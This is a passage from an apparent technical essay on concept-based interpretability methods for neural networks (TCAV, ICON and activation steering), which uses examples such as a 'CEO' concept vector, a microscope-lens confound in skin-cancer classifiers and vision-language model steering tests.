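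These differences between runs are too small to change most conclusions about textures, but they can be much larger elsewhere. In a small network for tabular data, the part of the SVM scores' variance that didn't shrink corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.27 at one layer.

To make the scores more stable, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures into several sets of modest size, fitting a vector with each, and averaging the scores. Averaging ten independent runs reduces a standard deviation of 0.056 to about 0.018. A single large set of random pictures is better for getting a stable vector. Neither method removes the variation that comes from the choice of CEO pictures. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues note in *ICON decomposition* (2026) that small changes to the example pictures can shift the scores substantially, so whoever chooses the pictures can distort the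 result, deliberately or not.

### Arms, aprons and suits

Several of Kim and colleagues' results concern ideas that were not among GoogLeNet's labels. Using only 30 pictures of each concept, they found that "arms" mattered more for the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts did. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a picture generated to match "dumbbell" also showed an arm holding the weight. This supports the result, because the two methods are different enough that they are unlikely to agree by chance.

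In 2017, vectors for "women" and "model women" raised the probability of "bikini". The second result led the researchers to look at the training pictures for "bikini", and they found that most showed professional models. They traced an effect of "baby" on "school bus" to pictures that included young children, and an effect of "red" on "cucumber" to pictures that included tomatoes and other red vegetables. In 2018 they reported that a vector for women was relevant to "apron".

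TCAV is useful in these examples because an analyst can form a hypothesis from a surprising score, then check it by looking at the training pictures. This works for arms, babies and red vegetables because they are visible in photographs, but an analyst can't tell by looking at ImageNet's "suit" pictures whether the people in them run companies.

The 2017 paper's remark that "CEOs wear suits" came from this kind of test. In that paper, Kim and colleagues added the vector to each picture's activations and counted how often the probability of the class rose. The network has a "suit" label but none for CEO, so the test must have measured how often adding a CEO vector made "suit" more probable. The paper discusses several other results in detail, but its text gives no number for this one. The 2018 results for the "suit" class concern types of tie and do not include CEO.

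A CEO vector probably makes "suit" more likely, but so would a vector for suits. The result would therefore be much weaker evidence for "CEO" than the dumbbell result is for "arms". It would show how the network's "suit" output responds to a direction that somebody has named "CEO", not that chief executives wear suits.

### Words printed on pictures

To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed on each. In one version of the data, the caption always matched the picture. In the others, they made the captions less reliable by replacing some with random words. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

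They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the rest of the picture. They also computed two kinds of concept vector, one from pictures of the class and one from captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled. The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy results. For cabs, the picture concept had a high score, and the networks could still recognise cabs without captions. For cucumbers, that score and the accuracy were both generally lower.

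This is good evidence that TCAV can measure what a network relies on when the concepts are concrete and easy to separate. It is less relevant to "CEO", because zebras, cabs and cucumbers were the networks' own labels, and shuffling the pixels removed nearly everything that normally appears with a caption. No similar procedure can do this for a chief executive. A fair test for concepts a network wasn't trained to classify would need a concept with a strong confound and a network that relies on either the concept or the confound, but not both.

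### A microscope the network never saw

Rane and colleagues ran a test much like this in August 2026 on skin photographs with nine diagnostic classes. They removed all the pictures that showed a microscope lens, then trained ten copies of the classifier VGG16, inserting an artificial lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures, depending on the copy. The more often the lens appeared with melanoma in training, the more the network's accuracy depended on the lens.

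The network trained without any pictures of the lens still encoded it in its early layers when the researchers showed it pictures that had one, but this information had largely disappeared a few layers before the output. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma pictures, the information remained all the way to the class scores. Being able to decode a concept from one layer is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses it in its predictions.

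The researchers then tested the clean network on sets of pictures in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A good measure should give the lens no importance in the last two layers at any correlation. The researchers also repeated the test on a network that relied somewhat on the lens, using a printed date that no network had seen in training and varying how often the date and the lens appeared together.

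| | Lens in the clean network | Date in the network that had learned the lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct importance | 0% | 0% |
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear classifier's accuracy | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation | Rises with the correlation |
| TCAV, difference of means | High and erratic | About 9% |
| TCAV, classifier's vector | High and erratic | Between 0.5% and 11% |

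The percentages are shares of the total importance that each method gave to 18 variables (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses). TCAV fails here even though it measures an effect on the output. If most pictures with a lens also show melanoma, the "lens" vector will partly point towards melanoma, and moving along it will change the melanoma score. A CEO vector could change the "suit" score in the same way.

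Rane and colleagues didn't apply a significance test to these scores. A test might have removed some of the erratic results, but probably not those caused by a strong correlation, since each refitted vector would contain the same mixture. A more serious objection is that they assume the correct score is zero. A network can respond to something it never learned about, for instance if the edge of the lens looks like the edge of a dark mole.

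### How ICON divides the credit

ICON (short for "Independent Canonical concepts") considers all the concepts together, instead of fitting a vector to each one separately. The analyst labels every picture for every concept and adds the network's target label to the list. ICON then looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|u\|=\|w\|=1}\ \text{Cov}(Hu,\ Cw)$$

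Here $H$ holds the activations, one row per picture, and $C$ holds the concept labels. ICON subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

It then divides the credit for each pair among the original concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight and credits it with all the variance it can explain. Each later concept is credited only with the additional variance it explains. If one weighted sum of activations exactly tracks whether a person is wearing a suit, and being a chief executive has a correlation of 0.8 with wearing a suit, then CEO tested alone would explain $0.8^2=64\%$ of the variance. ICON credits suits first, and because they explain all the variance, it credits CEO with none.

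The final importance of a concept is its share of all the variance in the layer. Together with the unexplained share $\sigma^2$, the shares add up to one:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

In the skin-cancer experiment, ICON's results followed the networks' actual reliance on the lens. The lens's share of the 18 variables' combined importance for the class scores rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the network trained with the lens in 90% of the melanoma pictures. These figures warrant caution because the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, and 42% to 55% at the class scores in the two networks that the researchers examined most closely.

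Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on artificial pictures, where they could calculate the true importance of each concept by changing it directly. ICON misplaced about 34% of the importance in one hidden layer and 22% in the next, compared with 52% and 39% for the best other method in each layer. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with relevant ones, linear classifiers assigned them 8 to 12 times as much importance as when they were uncorrelated, while ICON assigned them at most a fifth more.

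In a further experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. According to ICON, the main concept behind the network's answers was the person's sex. To check this, they trained another network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar check would be useful after any surprising result about gender in an image classifier.

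ICON can only credit concepts on the analyst's list, so if nobody had labelled the suits in the example above, CEO would have kept its 64%. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing or that the network represents one nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish these cases. ICON also assigns shared variance to the strongest concept by convention. If suits and chief executives always appeared together, no calculation could show which of them mattered.

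In the simulations, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled pictures, earlier than the other methods' error did. But its results are observational, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming them with targeted tests. For CEO, an analyst would need a few hundred portraits labelled for job, suit, tie, gender, age and setting, with enough exceptions to the usual combinations to separate these traits.

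### Adding and removing the vector

A more direct test is to change the activations by a noticeable amount and see how the network's predictions change. Conceptual sensitivity only describes the effect of a very small change. Suppose a score is zero until an activation reaches 3, then rises by 1 for each further unit. For a picture where the activation is 2, the sensitivity is zero, but adding 2 to the activation raises the score to 1.

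To add a concept, the analyst replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ and tries several values of $\alpha$. To remove it, the analyst can set the picture's projection onto $v$ to $m$, the average projection of the negative set:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v-m)\,v$$

This is usually safer than setting the projection to zero, which might be far from the value for any real photograph. Either way, the analyst needs to compare the result with changes of the same size along random vectors, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter a network's output.

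Recent work on vision-language models, which can describe a picture in words, often uses this kind of test. *Line of Sight* (2025) warns that linear classifiers can find directions with no causal role. It subtracts the average activations for one class of pictures from those for another, adds the difference to a new picture's activations, and checks whether the model describes the new class. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) swaps one concept for another of the same strength:

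$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

If the model now detects concept B in a picture of concept A, the vectors have some effect on its predictions. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the weights of linear classifiers in a similar way and finds that the models' descriptions can change as expected. It takes this as evidence that the models encode the concepts separately from others. That seems too strong, because a description can change as expected while other concepts change too.

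A negative result is also hard to interpret. Rane and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property from a model's activations often left its predictions unchanged. This could mean that the model didn't use the property, or that it had a second copy of the information in another direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for adding a concept in language models. The concept can be present but encoded nonlinearly, so adding a difference-of-means vector has no effect.

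Adding a vector can also change things the analyst meant to leave alone, as when adding a "necktie" vector to an image generator's activations also produced a moustache. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures this side effect as the average squared change along the directions $f$ of all other features:

$$\text{damage}=\mathbb{E}_f\left[\left(f\cdot(h'-h)\right)^2\right]$$

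If the CEO vector has a cosine of 0.8 with "suit" and 0.6 with "tie", adding one unit of it also adds 0.8 units along "suit" and 0.6 along "tie". Counting only these two features, the damage is $(0.64+0.36)/2=0.5$. The paper looks for the change that reaches a chosen alignment with the target with the least damage. For CEO, this would mean moving towards whatever distinguishes the job without changing "suit" or "tie". If the layer contains nothing that distinguishes the job, the change will be along noise.

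The analyst could add the CEO vector to GoogLeNet's activations for a few hundred pictures and record the average change in all 1,000 class scores, then do the same with vectors for "suit", "tie" and "office". If a weighted sum of the changes from these three vectors closely matches the changes from the CEO vector, the network responds to "CEO" as it would to a man's work clothes and surroundings. The analyst could then repeat the test with the part of the CEO vector that remains after removing the three directions. If this part has no more effect than a random vector, there is no sign that the predictions depend on anything in the CEO vector besides clothes and offices.

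A vision-language model can produce the word "CEO", which allows a test that isn't possible with GoogLeNet. The analyst could add the vector to the model's activations for a photograph of someone in a T-shirt in a park, then ask the model to describe the person. If the answer mentions a suit, the vector represents clothing. If it mentions a chief executive but no suit, the model associates the vector with the job title, though perhaps only through the stereotype in its training captions.
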